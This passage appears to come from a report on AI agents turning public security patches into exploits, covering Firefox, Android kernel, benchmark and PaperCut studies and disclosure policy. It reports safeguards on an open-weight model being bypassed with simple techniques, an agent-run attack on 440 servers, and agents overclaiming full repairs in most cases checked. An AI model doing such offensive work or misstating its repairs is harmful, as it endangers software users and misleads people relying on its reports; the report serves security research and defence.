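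After the fix, the case for publishing was much stronger. Anthropic had already shown that a model could exploit Firefox patches, so the general method was public. Epoch then showed that attackers no longer needed a restricted model, which is important for companies deciding how quickly to install updates and for projects deciding how to release fixes. Waiting another week or two would have given more people time to restart their browsers, and the warning would have been nearly as useful, since new fixes appear before every release. However, the extra protection would have been modest because attackers could already study the fixes in Firefox 159.

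### Chrome and the missing safeguards

Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They suggest that better prompts might succeed, or a stronger open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was due in early November.

The security company XBOW had more success with a closed model. It used a publicly available OpenAI model to combine three Chrome bugs into an attack that could run code on Windows, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The work took six days, and Google has since fixed all three bugs. XBOW is a specialist firm and its attack was "AI-assisted", so the result shows that people using current models can build working attacks on Chrome, not that an agent could do so alone from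 public fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3's cyber ability six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match the one XBOW used by about May 2027.

No provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked any of Epoch's work, and the model never refused. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. Z.ai's two-week delay in August evidently did not produce safeguards that could catch such activity.

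Anthropic had found the same weakness a month earlier. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's experience is consistent with its finding. Stricter filters would also hinder defenders, who make many of the same requests when testing their own software, and wouldn't affect people who run the model on their own hardware. Research teams can't count on a provider to notice when a test on known flaws turns into an attack on a live system.

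### Weekly updates and staggered fixes

Mozilla had started to shorten the patch gap before Epoch's report. In July it announced that it would double the pace of Firefox releases from about once a month (Sood, 2026, *Firefox is doubling its update pace*). The faster schedule began in September, and with smaller updates in between, users now get a new version about every week. *Firefox 161 Security Update* (Gonzales, 2026) covered version 161 on 25 November, four weeks after version 159. The six versions Epoch tested came out at roughly this faster pace, and GLM-5.3 still compromised all of them.

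A simple calculation shows why weekly updates are not enough. Suppose a fix needs three days of testing after it appears in the source code and then waits for the next scheduled update. If fixes appear evenly over time, the average wait is three days plus half the interval between updates:

| Interval between updates | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 3 days | 17 days | 31 days |
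| 14 days | 3 days | 10 days | 17 days |
| 7 days | 3 days | 6.5 days | 10 days |
| 1 day | 3 days | 3.5 days | 4 days |

The average for a 28-day schedule is close to the 19-day median in Anthropic's study. Weekly updates cut that average by more than half, but GLM-5.3 needed at most two days. Under these assumptions, even daily updates would be too slow unless Mozilla tested each fix before making it public.

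Mozilla is therefore also trying to make each public fix less useful to attackers. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) describes a plan by Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley to release fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times. An attacker might then learn from a fix how to take over the sandboxed process, but would not find another fix showing how to escape the sandbox. Mozilla has set no date for the change, which requires coordinating several development processes, and does not want it to slow down repairs.

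The plan to stagger fixes would have blocked an attack that relied on two public fixes at once. It would have done less against the attacks on the most recent versions, in which GLM-5.3 found the missing flaw itself. Staggering therefore works only if Mozilla finds and fixes such flaws before attackers do. Mozilla has been searching for them with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since February, and has since released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same part of 2025. Until users have the update, each fix also gives attackers a hint. Firefox 159 alone contained 167 security fixes, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

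Mozilla acknowledged the risk. Its own team had seen signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the fixes for bugs that stronger models had found. Antipov's account does not mention Epoch, so it is unclear whether Epoch's findings prompted any part of the plan. Mozilla has also gone back to keeping its regression tests secret until the patch is released.

Epoch's advice overlaps with Mozilla's plan. Epoch recommends that developers avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine, move fixes from beta to release faster, and keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. Once an update is out, attackers can uncover the fixes by comparing the old and new programs, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do this.

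For Firefox, the remaining delay is mostly the time people take to restart their browser. The researchers are more worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

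## The November 2026 Android study, where patches took months to arrive

Firefox users can usually install a fix within weeks of its appearance in the source code. Fixes take much longer to reach Android phones, because many start in the Linux kernel and several groups of developers have to copy each one first. On 25 November 2026 Shehada and Qian posted *Aftershock*, a study of what an attacker could do during that delay. They had agents turn public Linux fixes into attacks on Android, then measured how long the same fixes took to reach Google's Pixel phones.

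### From 10,301 flaws to 17 exploits

The study started with every Linux kernel CVE disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026. Most of these flaws don't matter on a phone, because Android leaves out much of Linux and blocks ordinary apps from reaching much of the rest. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model.

| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel CVEs | 10,301 |
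| Relevant to Android | 1,233 |
| Effect serious enough to pursue | 612 |
| Present in an Android version suitable for testing | 152 |
| Reproduced on a virtual Android phone | 38 |
| Turned into a verified exploit | 17 |

Android's own restrictions eliminated more of the 152 candidates than any other cause. More than 60% of the failed reproductions stopped because an ordinary app lacked the necessary permission.

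Each successful exploit was an app that took full control of the phone without special permissions. A real attacker would still have to get the victim to install it. To verify an exploit, a program outside the agent's reach installed the app on a fresh virtual phone and checked whether the app could read a secret from a protected file. As in ExploitGym, a second language model then checked whether the app used the assigned flaw.

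The median exploit took 14.3 agent-hours and cost $321, not counting failures. The whole project cost $28,770 in model use, or $1,692 per exploit. The price is also falling, and at the promotional rates on OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the median exploit would cost between about $214 and $257.

Fifteen of the 17 exploits worked at least eight times out of ten on fresh virtual phones. Of the other two, one worked three times and the other once. Agents reproduced another 21 flaws but could not exploit them to the required standard. In 16 of those cases, the attempt ended when the agent reached its spending limit of $1,250, so a larger budget would probably have produced more exploits.

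Shehada and Qian also tried nine of the exploits on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. Twelve of the 14 trials succeeded, and both failures involved the same flaw on the Pixel 9. They had loaded each phone with firmware that still contained the flaw being tested, so the trials show that an exploit developed on a virtual phone can work on real hardware, but not that all nine would have worked on a phone that was fully updated at the time.

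### One fix, many patch dates

After developers copy a Linux fix into the Android kernel, Google still has to include it in one of the dated branches that phone makers use to build their firmware. The phone's owner, or an employer that manages the phone, then has to install the update. Someone could truthfully call the flaw "patched" after any of these steps.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same research group, notes that developers often need dozens of days to carry a fix from one version of Linux to another, and that some fixes wait more than half a year because somebody overlooked them. *Aftershock* quantifies the Android part of the route by counting pairs, each made up of one flaw and one kernel branch or phone model.

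| Delay | Pairs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Linux fix to Google's monthly Android branches | 201 | 21.5 days |
| Linux fix to Pixel firmware | 8 | 181 days |
| CVE publication to Pixel firmware | 8 | 149.5 days |
| Linux fix to the latest firmware checked, flaw still open | 9 | At least 154 days |

The first row covers only branches that initially lacked the fix and later received it. Including the 196 measurable pairs that never received it raises the median to at least 71.4 days. Even so, most of the delay for Pixel owners came after Google had the fix in its own code.

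The dated branches explain part of the delay. They receive only selected fixes from the main Android code, so a phone can get regular kernel updates and still miss a particular fix. For one flaw, a branch with the fix was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on a branch without it until at least 15 September, through three firmware releases and two kernel updates. In four of the eight patched pairs, the fix arrived only when the phone moved to another branch.

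The 181-day median comes from only eight pairs, which cover six flaws and two Google phone models. One fix took between 60 and 90 days to arrive, three took between 90 and 180, and four took longer than 180 days but less than a year. With so few cases, one or two more could move the median by weeks. Eight pairs are too few to support the claim in the paper's abstract that 181 days is the median for all 17 exploited flaws.

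The true typical delay could well be longer, because the median leaves out the nine pairs that were still open. Shehada and Qian cite a 2021 paper by Zhang, Zhang, Qian and Lau that had already found that kernel fixes often took months or years to reach Android devices.

Attackers were using this delay before language models could help them. According to Google's *Monitoring Surveillance Vendors* (2022), a set of conference slides, a surveillance vendor attacked an up-to-date Android phone in 2021 through a flaw that the Linux developers had quickly fixed in their own code. The phone's owner had no update to install. Google noted that it had seen such cases before, and it counted the flaw as a zero-day even though the Linux developers knew about it.

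### A wait of 181 days

In the earlier example, the test took place 181 days after the model's training cutoff. By coincidence, 181 days is also the median delay for the Pixels. If the researchers wait that long for a fix to reach users, the window of usable flaws is

*t* − *c* − *w* = 181 − 181 = 0 days.

A 90-day wait leaves some flaws to test agents on, but seven of the eight fixes had not reached the Pixels by then. CyberGym's three-month rule would therefore have protected few Pixel owners. Even after 181 days, about half of the fixes had not arrived.

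*Aftershock* would have had a slightly longer window for choosing flaws. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff as 16 February 2026, 282 days before the paper came out. If the 181-day wait is counted from disclosure to publication, the paper could have used only flaws disclosed in the 101 days after the cutoff, up to 28 May. Shehada and Qian set no such limit and included flaws disclosed as late as September.

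A waiting period long enough for every flaw to be patched would have left no flaws to test. One fix spent 304 days in Google's Android kernel code before it reached the Pixel 9, longer than the period between the model's cutoff and the paper. Nobody could know how long to wait for the nine open pairs, and some fixes never arrive. In 114 of the pairs of flaw and kernel branch, Google stopped supporting the branch after Linux had a fix but before the branch received it.

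Researchers could instead decide case by case, publishing the details of each flaw once particular phones have the fix. Shehada and Qian tracked Pixel firmware closely enough to do this, but they would still have had to choose which phones to wait for. Waiting for every Android manufacturer might never end, while waiting only for Google would leave owners of other phones exposed.

Researchers can run the test before patches arrive, provided that the agents work in isolation. A team can test agents on a flaw disclosed last week, publish the success rate, and withhold the flaw's name until phones are patched. Readers would get a result free of contamination, but for some months they could not check which flaws it was based on.

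### Recall or easier targets

Ten of the 38 reproduced flaws already had a published exploit when the experiments ran. The agents exploited 7 of those 10 (70%), but only 10 of the other 28 (36%). Memorisation would produce this sort of gap. The agents could not search the general web, so copying during the run is unlikely to explain it. The samples are small, though, and if publication made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 8% of the time.

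The dates also make memorisation unlikely. Nine of the ten flaws have 2026 CVE numbers. The lowest-numbered entered the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on 25 March, more than five weeks after the model's cutoff, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-23394* (2026). CVE numbers broadly rise with time, and the available dates for other flaws in the group fit that pattern. Kaspersky's *KLA91020* (2026) dates one, known as Dirty Frag, to 8 May, and NVD's *CVE-2026-46215* (2026) gives 28 May for another. In *Linux*, a message to a security mailing list on 8 July, Orgis (2026) pointed readers to a public write-up of a third, GhostLock. A comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64560 kernel* (2026) reported public exploit code for a fourth on 4 August.

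CVE numbers are therefore a rough guide to which of the 38 flaws became public after the cutoff. The dividing line in the table is the flaw published on 25 March.

| Flaws exploited | Exploit already published | No published exploit found |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered before the dividing line | 1 of 1 | 7 of 19 |
| Numbered from the dividing line on | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 7 of 10 | 10 of 28 |

Among the newer flaws, the model still did twice as well on those with a published exploit, even though it is very unlikely to have seen the exploits in training. If that difference is real, something other than memory must explain it. A model that depended on recall should also have done better on the older flaws, but overall the agents exploited 9 of the 18 newer flaws and 8 of the 20 older ones.

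The more likely explanation is that the flaws with published exploits were easier. All ten were known to be exploitable on at least some version of Linux, but some of the other 28 may be impossible to exploit on Android. In five cases, the agent concluded that there was no workable route and gave up before reaching its spending limit.

The model may also have seen some of the fixes before its cutoff, but that would have given it little advantage, because every agent received the fix. It knew many established methods of attacking kernels, and Shehada and Qian accept that these may come from its training data. Human experts also learn such methods from published work, and knowing them is different from remembering the answer to a particular test question.

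### What the paper gives away

Shehada and Qian published far more about the flaws in their study than Anthropic or Epoch AI did about theirs. They name all 38 and mark the 17 that their agents exploited. They report how reliably each exploit worked and, for nine of them, on which Pixel models. They also describe the agents' techniques, including five they consider new. OpenAI had earlier reported new techniques in Linux exploits but, as Shehada and Qian point out, gave no technical details.

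The OpenAI project was much larger. In a single run in mid-October, an unreleased model produced 948 exploits against an ordinary desktop version of Linux, at about $1,279 each, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. The model had found the bugs itself, so publishing the details could have exposed flaws that had no fix. The flaws in *Aftershock* all had public fixes, although many phones did not have them installed.

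The paper contains no ethics or disclosure statement and does not announce a release of code, exploits or transcripts. It also does not mention any contact with Google before publication, so readers cannot know whether the researchers told Google privately.

As in other tests on N-days, disclosure rules did not oblige the testers to tell anyone. Google could still have learned from a private message that these flaws gave an app full control of a Pixel. Reports of new phone flaws normally include that kind of information. Google Project Zero (2026) describes a Pixel flaw that one of its researchers reported on 24 November 2025. The Android rewards programme rated it high in severity, and the researcher's account of the exploit came out about six months after the report. Linux fixes, however, usually reach Google without an Android severity rating.

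The list of the 17 flaws that yielded exploits would save an attacker more than three-quarters of the cost of repeating the project, even without any exploit code. Repeating the entire project would cost about $28,770, most of it spent on flaws that never yielded an exploit. An attacker with the list could skip those flaws and spend about $6,490. One who wanted only a single exploit would save less money but could avoid a long series of failures.

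A leaked or published exploit would also remain useful after its original target was gone. Shehada and Qian asked their agents to adapt each of the 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch. All 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was about $12 for the newer version and $33 for the neighbouring branch, though the hardest attempt cost $838. Someone with one working exploit can therefore attack many other unpatched versions for little money, which is a good reason to keep the exploits private.

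The names add more danger for some flaws than for others. Anyone could already download an exploit for seven of the 17, though not always one that worked on Android. For the other ten, *Aftershock* may be the first public evidence that the flaw can be exploited on a phone.

Several of the named flaws were still open on Pixels in mid-September, when the study's firmware records end. The paper appeared 71 days later and does not give their status on that day. Google may have fixed some or all of them by then. If any were still open, readers could learn from the paper which known flaws still worked against current phones. The researchers could have withheld the names of the open flaws and the details of the new techniques for a few months. The success rate, costs and delays would have supported their main argument almost as well.

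### Helping vendors decide what to fix first

Shehada and Qian argue that their method is as useful to defenders as to attackers. A phone maker could use it to sort through Linux fixes, reproduce the dangerous bugs and check that a copied fix works. Google could also apply it to bug reports before a fix exists, and add temporary protections where the danger is greatest.

Better sorting seems necessary. By October 2026, Google's Android Security Bulletins, the monthly notices of security fixes, had listed only three of the 17 flaws. Shehada and Qian suggest that without such a signal, a fix may have to wait for a routine move to a new branch. Three of the unlisted flaws fit this account, with fixes reaching the Pixels 153 to 192 days after repaired kernel versions were available for those phones. Linux specialists also struggle to keep up. Orgis wrote that he had expected to hear about GhostLock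 on the security mailing list, and wondered whether people had given up tracking serious kernel flaws.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for a company like Google. Narrowing 33 months of kernel CVEs to 152 candidates cost the researchers $1,164, and trying to reproduce them all cost another $1,129. Shehada and Qian estimate that sorting every Linux change, including those without a CVE number, would cost nearly $15,000 for one early stage alone, which a large phone maker could still easily afford.

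Publicity may also speed up repairs. For GhostLock and Dirty Frag, which had attracted wide attention, the fix reached Pixels a median of 96 days after a repaired Android kernel became available, compared with 161 days for less prominent flaws. This compares three pairs with five, and Shehada and Qian caution that other differences between the flaws could explain it. Even with publicity, repairs were slow. A write-up showing how to exploit GhostLock on Android was public for 62 days before fixed Pixel firmware came out. Another flaw was still open on the newest Pixel firmware in the study 44 days after someone published an exploit demonstrated on a Pixel 10 Pro.

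The two researchers could have given Google the same list of priorities in private. The argument for naming the flaws publicly is stronger for the many other companies that build Android phones, since the researchers could not easily contact them all, and some might ignore a private warning. Those companies need to know which fixes to install first, and have less use for an account of how the agents got around Android's defences, which mainly helps the developers of those defences and people trying to defeat them.

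## MobileCybench and ZeroDayBench, two ways to avoid releasing live exploits

The Android study named flaws that some phones may still have had. In 2026 two other groups designed benchmarks to avoid that problem. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley released *MobileCybench* in September and plan to publish each flaw it uses once that flaw is fixed. *ZeroDayBench*, released in March, uses artificial flaws that no deployed program contains.

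### Checks that need no known flaw

MobileCybench contains 13 open-source Android apps, including Home Assistant, which controls household devices, and the learning platform Moodle. All but one come with their own server, and each has sample accounts and data. The agent either writes a malicious app for the victim's phone or uses an ordinary account on the server to harm another user. It has two hours to submit one exploit. The evaluator runs that exploit on a fresh copy of the app, then applies hidden checks called probes, of which there are 495 in all.

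Each check tests a security property, something that should stay true whatever an attacker does. For example, Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app on the phone should be able to change the recorded location. The check compares the location stored on the server before and after the attack. If the location has changed, the exploit broke the property.

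The check looks for damage rather than a particular coding mistake, so it can score flaws that were unknown when the researchers wrote it. An agent running GPT-5.5 faked the phone's location through an unreported flaw, and the check detected it. Home Assistant has since fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-54318. CyberGym's method, which compares a program before and after a patch, works only when a patch exists. Looking for crashes needs no patch but would miss a faked location. In MobileCybench, all 124 successful runs set off a check written for the specific app being tested, while the 81 general checks for crashes, leaked secrets and similar damage never detected anything.

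The method depends on the researchers thinking of the right properties to check, which took them about 30 hours per app. When they tried their own exploits for the 24 flaws in their collection, five set off none of the app-specific checks. An agent that used one of those five could have succeeded and scored nothing. The true share of missed attacks may be higher, since the same team found most of the flaws and wrote the checks. False alarms seem less of a problem, since no check went off in 25 runs without an attack.

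The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, used a malicious app to attack 13 apps without seeing their source code, and succeeded against seven. As a remote attacker, it succeeded against only two of 12. Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported flaws, and the agents exploited 18 of them. By publication, the apps' maintainers had confirmed 12 of the 23 and patched seven.

### Release by fix, not by date

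The researchers published all 13 environments, all 495 checks and the software that runs the test. They also released vulnerable and patched versions of the apps for five flaws that were already public. They plan to add the other flaws to the benchmark as fixes ship. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs and gave no release date, but the paper prints most of the Home Assistant exploit.

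A fixed waiting period can expire before a slow project releases a patch, as happened with many Android phones. MobileCybench avoids this by waiting for the fix, but its plan allows no time for the fix to reach users. Phones often update apps automatically, but owners of home servers may have to install updates themselves. The plan also puts no pressure on maintainers, unlike Project Zero's deadline, and the benchmark will leave out any flaw that a project never fixes.

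### What the environments give away

The paper withholds the details of unpublished flaws, but for each flaw that an agent exploited, it names the app, the kind of attacker and the agents that succeeded. Twelve of those flaws, in nine apps, were still secret at publication. A few environments use older releases, so some of the 12 may not exist in current versions. For the rest, an attacker has a shortlist of apps known to have a flaw, a practice copy of each, and checks that confirm when an attack works.

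Some of these flaws are also easy to find, and withholding the exploit for such a flaw protects very little. All five agents exploited the same four flaws, all of them secret. In one app, every agent exploited the same unpublished flaw in every remote-attacker run. The four runs there with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost an average of $3.50 each.

In the researchers' defence, the apps and their source code were already public, and an attacker could have set up the same test alone. But the benchmark saves attackers that work and shows which apps the test is likely to find flaws in. The researchers could have avoided singling out those apps by leaving names out of the detailed results until fixes shipped, and readers would have lost little. Readers would have lost much more if the researchers had held back the environments, because 10 of the 13 apps have at least one flaw in the researchers'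 collection.

### What outsiders can check without the logs

| Result | Check available to outsiders |
|---|---|
| The checks stay silent when nobody attacks | Repeat the test with the published software |
| Agents succeed against a certain share of apps | Run new agents on the same apps; the original 500 runs cost about $14 each |
| The newly found flaws are real | Read the public advisories for six of them and a public bug report for a seventh; the rest depend on the researchers' word for now |
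| Agents exploited 12 unpublished flaws | None until the researchers release those flaws |
| Few successful agents looked up an answer | None without the logs |

Repeating the test might produce different results. Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5 at least once in 42% of the runs with a surviving log, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25%, even though the researchers had the company's approval for security work. Someone without that approval would probably see more refusals and lower scores. The logs of the three agents that ran on other companies' models contained no refusals.

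The last row of the table matters most for contamination. The researchers searched the logs for signs that agents had read about the flaws online. Thirteen of the 124 successful runs fetched web pages with the agent's built-in tool, and four looked up a public advisory, each time for the old ownCloud flaw that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited. Ten successful runs had no surviving log, and nobody outside the team can repeat the search.

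A list of the pages each agent opened would have settled much of the argument over the Illinois study at little risk. Such a list would be riskier here because many of the pages contained the apps' source code, and the file names could lead an attacker to an unfixed flaw. The researchers could still publish the list for flaws that are already public. They could also have published hashes of all the logs, as Anthropic did for its unpublished findings, to prove later that nobody had edited them.

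### P2Patch and fixes that left a gap

An October study, *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), applied a similar release rule to much older flaws. It describes a system in which one agent attacks a program, a second repairs it, and the first then tries to get around the repair. The researchers tested the system on 101 flaws from the CVE catalogue and other public records. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found another way in after the repair had stopped the original attack.

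To score the repairs, the researchers wrote 390 proofs of concept by hand and hid them from the agents. The official fixes blocked 324 of these, but the other 66 still worked, so some fixes had left a way to trigger the same weakness. For example, the Java project plexus-utils fixed a flaw in 2016 and closed the remaining gap only in 2025. Projects later closed 14 of the gaps, at a median of just over two years after the official fix.

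These cases show a weakness in every waiting period based on a patch's age. Waiting 90 days, as Xiao and colleagues did, or even a full year would not have helped plexus-utils users, because the patch they installed was incomplete. Researchers who publish an exploit for an old flaw can check for this by also running it against the newest version.

Iranmanesh and colleagues withheld 30 of the 66 proofs that still worked after the official fix, because they could not confirm that the projects had closed the gaps. They withheld another 16 whose test code touched the same gaps, and published the remaining 344, or 88% of the collection. They will release each withheld proof when its project ships a fix or the maintainers agree that publication is safe. Until then, maintainers and other researchers can ask for access. The team told the eight projects responsible about the nine gaps it knew were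 still open. Two of the code repositories had been inactive for more than two years, so their gaps may never be fixed.

MobileCybench could release only five of its 24 flaws at first, because most were new. P2Patch could release far more because most of its proofs were for flaws that projects had fixed long ago. But its rule, too, makes no allowance for the time users need to install a fix, even though many of the affected programs are libraries inside other products.

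The paper also reveals some of what the team meant to protect. Its tables list every flaw with its project, its type and the number of proofs that survived the official fix, although the researchers write that public materials describe the open gaps only by type of weakness and in aggregate. Forty entries have at least one surviving proof. Some of those gaps have since closed, but an attacker could still use the tables to choose which fixes to examine. The team also published the system that searches for gaps, which cost an average of $2.09 per flaw with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

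### Putting a known kind of flaw into other code

ZeroDayBench removes the need to wait for a fix by testing agents on flaws added to copies of open-source programs. Each of its 22 critical flaws is of a known type, added to a program that did not have it. The agent has to find and repair the flaw.

An exploit for a transplanted flaw works only against the altered copy, because the program's real releases never contained the flaw. Users have nothing to patch, so the waiting period *w* in the earlier formula falls to zero. Researchers could publish every exploit and transcript on the first day without endangering anyone through the transplanted flaws. Direct contamination is also impossible for any model whose training ended before the benchmark came out, because the altered code did not exist before then.

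An agent that searches real code for an artificial flaw may still find a genuine one, and a published transcript would then reveal a zero-day. Running each exploit against the unaltered program would catch most such cases. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution in *SEC-bench Pro*, a benchmark of 344 flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel, by running each submission on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions. Their work uncovered three real flaws in browser engines, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google.

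ZeroDayBench gives the agent one of five levels of information about the flaw, ranging from so little that the agent has to search the whole program to so much that most of the remaining work is the repair. Comparing results across levels helps show whether an agent fails because it cannot find the flaw or cannot fix it. The Illinois study made a similar but cruder comparison by removing the CVE descriptions.

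The developers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, and concluded that these models could not yet solve the tasks on their own. This result is no longer a good guide to what agents can do. In SEC-bench Pro, first released two months later, GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks. The agent in that benchmark receives information from a bug report and has to trigger the flaw but not repair it, though the tasks involve some of the most complex software in common use.

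### Limits of transplanted flaws

An artificial flaw may be easier to spot than a natural one. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper about a system that uses language models to find flaws, warns that synthetic test cases have telltale structural patterns. It cites earlier work in which models did much worse on flaws from real projects than on synthetic ones. This should be less of a problem when a flaw is transplanted into a real program, because the agent still has to search a large body of genuine code. Even so, a transplanted flaw may be a single missing check in otherwise careful code, while many natural flaws arise from how several parts of a program interact.

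An agent with internet access could also take a shortcut by downloading the official version of the program and comparing it with the altered copy. Cutting off the internet prevents that, but a model may have been trained on the original code and notice that a few lines look wrong without understanding why they are dangerous. Researchers could test whether an agent is only detecting edits by adding harmless changes as decoys and checking whether it reports them as often as the real flaws.

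A transplanted flaw also resembles the one it came from. ZeroDayBench calls its flaws novel, whereas Lee and colleagues list the benchmark among those that use real CVEs. Both descriptions are reasonable, since each flaw puts a known kind of mistake in a new place. A model that has read about the original may recognise the pattern and adapt the published fix. This takes real skill, but it shows less about how an agent would handle an unfamiliar flaw. Comparing scores for flaws with famous and obscure originals would help measure the effect, though 22 flaws are too few to give much confidence in the result.

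Publication eventually spoils this test like any other, but its developers can replace the flaws without waiting for new disclosures. They can also keep a second set private without hiding anything that users need to know. The main drawback is the labour involved. Lee and colleagues point out that people have to construct ZeroDayBench's tasks by hand, which probably explains why it has only 22 flaws.

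Artificial flaws also lack outside confirmation. When an agent finds a naturally occurring flaw, the software's maintainers can confirm it and judge how serious it is. Nobody maintains the altered copies in ZeroDayBench, so readers rely on its developers' judgement that all 22 flaws are critical.

### A collection that stays private

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) kept the entire test secret in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, an October study of five pieces of software. Four contain real flaws that the researchers had investigated and privately reported, and the fifth is an artificial variant of a communication protocol. Some of the real flaws were still unpatched when the agents attacked them, and these had no public advisory or fix for the agents to look up.

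The researchers had agents both attack and repair each flaw, and scored each task from 0 to 1. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five environments and lower in the other three. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. Because the two tasks have different scoring rules, a higher attack score does not prove that a model is better at attacking than at repairing. The study therefore gives no general answer to the question in its title.

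Its results on incomplete repairs are more useful. The researchers examined 524 periods during the defenders' work in which the original exploit had stopped working and the code did not change between tests. In 92 of them, or 18%, another exploit still worked. The agents also often overestimated their own repairs. Among flaws in the private collection, agents claimed a full repair in 12 cases with known scores, and nine of those received less than full marks.

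Heldt and colleagues published the scores, their analysis scripts and a list of hashes, but not the software, exploits, patches or transcripts. They replaced program names with labels and hid the types of weakness, so they revealed much less about unfixed flaws than MobileCybench or P2Patch did. They say they withheld this information to protect users until fixes arrive and to keep the answers away from future models. Other researchers can apply for controlled access to the full environments.

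Anyone can use the public files to recalculate the tables, which would expose an arithmetic mistake but not an unfair test. In two environments, every model's average repair score was zero. The flaws may have been very hard to fix, or the scoring program may have rejected good repairs. The researchers tried to rule out such errors by running 41 of their checks, all from one task, on working and deliberately broken versions of the software. They did not complete the same test for a whole set of checks. Someone with access to the environments could find out whether the scoring program rejects good repairs by writing and submitting one, so the offer of controlled access is essential to the study.

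The collection is not fully private, because the agents' work on unpatched flaws passed through the companies that ran the models, as it did in Epoch's Firefox tests. If a company kept the material and trained on it, later models would have an advantage that outsiders could not detect. The flaws will also stop being a clean test once the vendors publish fixes and advisories.

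## The PaperCut attacks and whether published exploits add to harm

Researchers withhold exploits and transcripts because they expect real attackers to use them. The best-documented chance to check this expectation for AI agents came on 31 August 2026, when an attacker set agents to work on PaperCut, print-management software common in schools and offices. Four days earlier, PaperCut's maker had warned that attackers were breaking into its customers' servers. The attackers were combining two flaws to run programs on PaperCut servers, and any server reachable from the internet was vulnerable.

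GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers by luring them to its own sensors, traced the new campaign to an attacker who probably speaks Russian. The attacker ran hundreds of agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but powered them with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. The agents broke into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, counting Puerto Rico separately from the United States. GreyNoise could name 395 of the affected organisations. Educational institutions owned 204 of the servers, probably more because many of them buy PaperCut than because the attacker targeted them.

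The agents started at 14:44 UTC by downloading the vendor's advisory and copies of PaperCut from before and after the patch. Just over an hour later, they had compared the copies and were developing exploits. They broke into their first real target, in Australia, at 18:39, just under four hours after starting. The full campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

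Most of the break-ins went no further than the print server or some stolen passwords. The agents collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and gained administrator control of the whole network at 12 organisations. That number could have risen later, because the attacker had not followed up on many of the other break-ins when GreyNoise last looked. GreyNoise's timeline places the first of the 12 in Australia, but its country table shows none there, so one of them is wrong.

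A person was still involved throughout. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an analysis of files the attacker had left on an open web server, describes a user who made requests and interrupted long scans. Blackpoint concludes that the campaign was not fully autonomous, and that AI mainly reduced the effort of building, debugging and retrying the attack. The attacker also had some experience. GreyNoise had seen the same internet address attack products from at least five other companies since early July.

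### Whether the agents had an exploit to copy

PaperCut's flaws were zero-days at first. Horizon3's *PaperCut NG/MF Authentication Bypass and Unsafe Dynamic Class Loading Vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Huntress saw attacks on its customers on 26 August, a day before the advisory. The first emergency patch came out on 28 August, and the CVE numbers followed the same day.

Security companies soon worked out the attack for themselves. By 30 August, Huntress had rebuilt all of it against an ordinary PaperCut server, as described in its *PaperCut Actively Exploited*. Rapid7 had a technical overview online by 28 August but kept editing it until 1 September, so the first version may have contained less detail. watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* reports that by 30 August, so many strangers were probing a fourth company's decoy servers that the company believed working knowledge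 of the flaws was public.

It is harder to establish when finished exploit code appeared. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) noted on 31 August that Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made exploits, had a module for the flaws. An update from the same day in HOL's *PaperCut NG/MF unauth admin config plus class-loading* (2026) mentions that the module had been submitted. HOL must have written the update after 14:55 UTC, ten minutes after the agents started, because it cites a government file released at that time. Neither page gives the time of the submission. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-81578* (2026) counted eight public repositories with exploit code by about 2 September and rated two of the five it sampled as ready to use in an attack, but it did not date the repositories.

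Some exploit code may therefore have been public when the agents began. GreyNoise's timeline shows that they searched for it but not what they found. Either way, they did their own work first. The files Blackpoint recovered show the agents comparing the two versions of PaperCut, reproducing the attack in a private lab and building a tool to run it against many servers at once.

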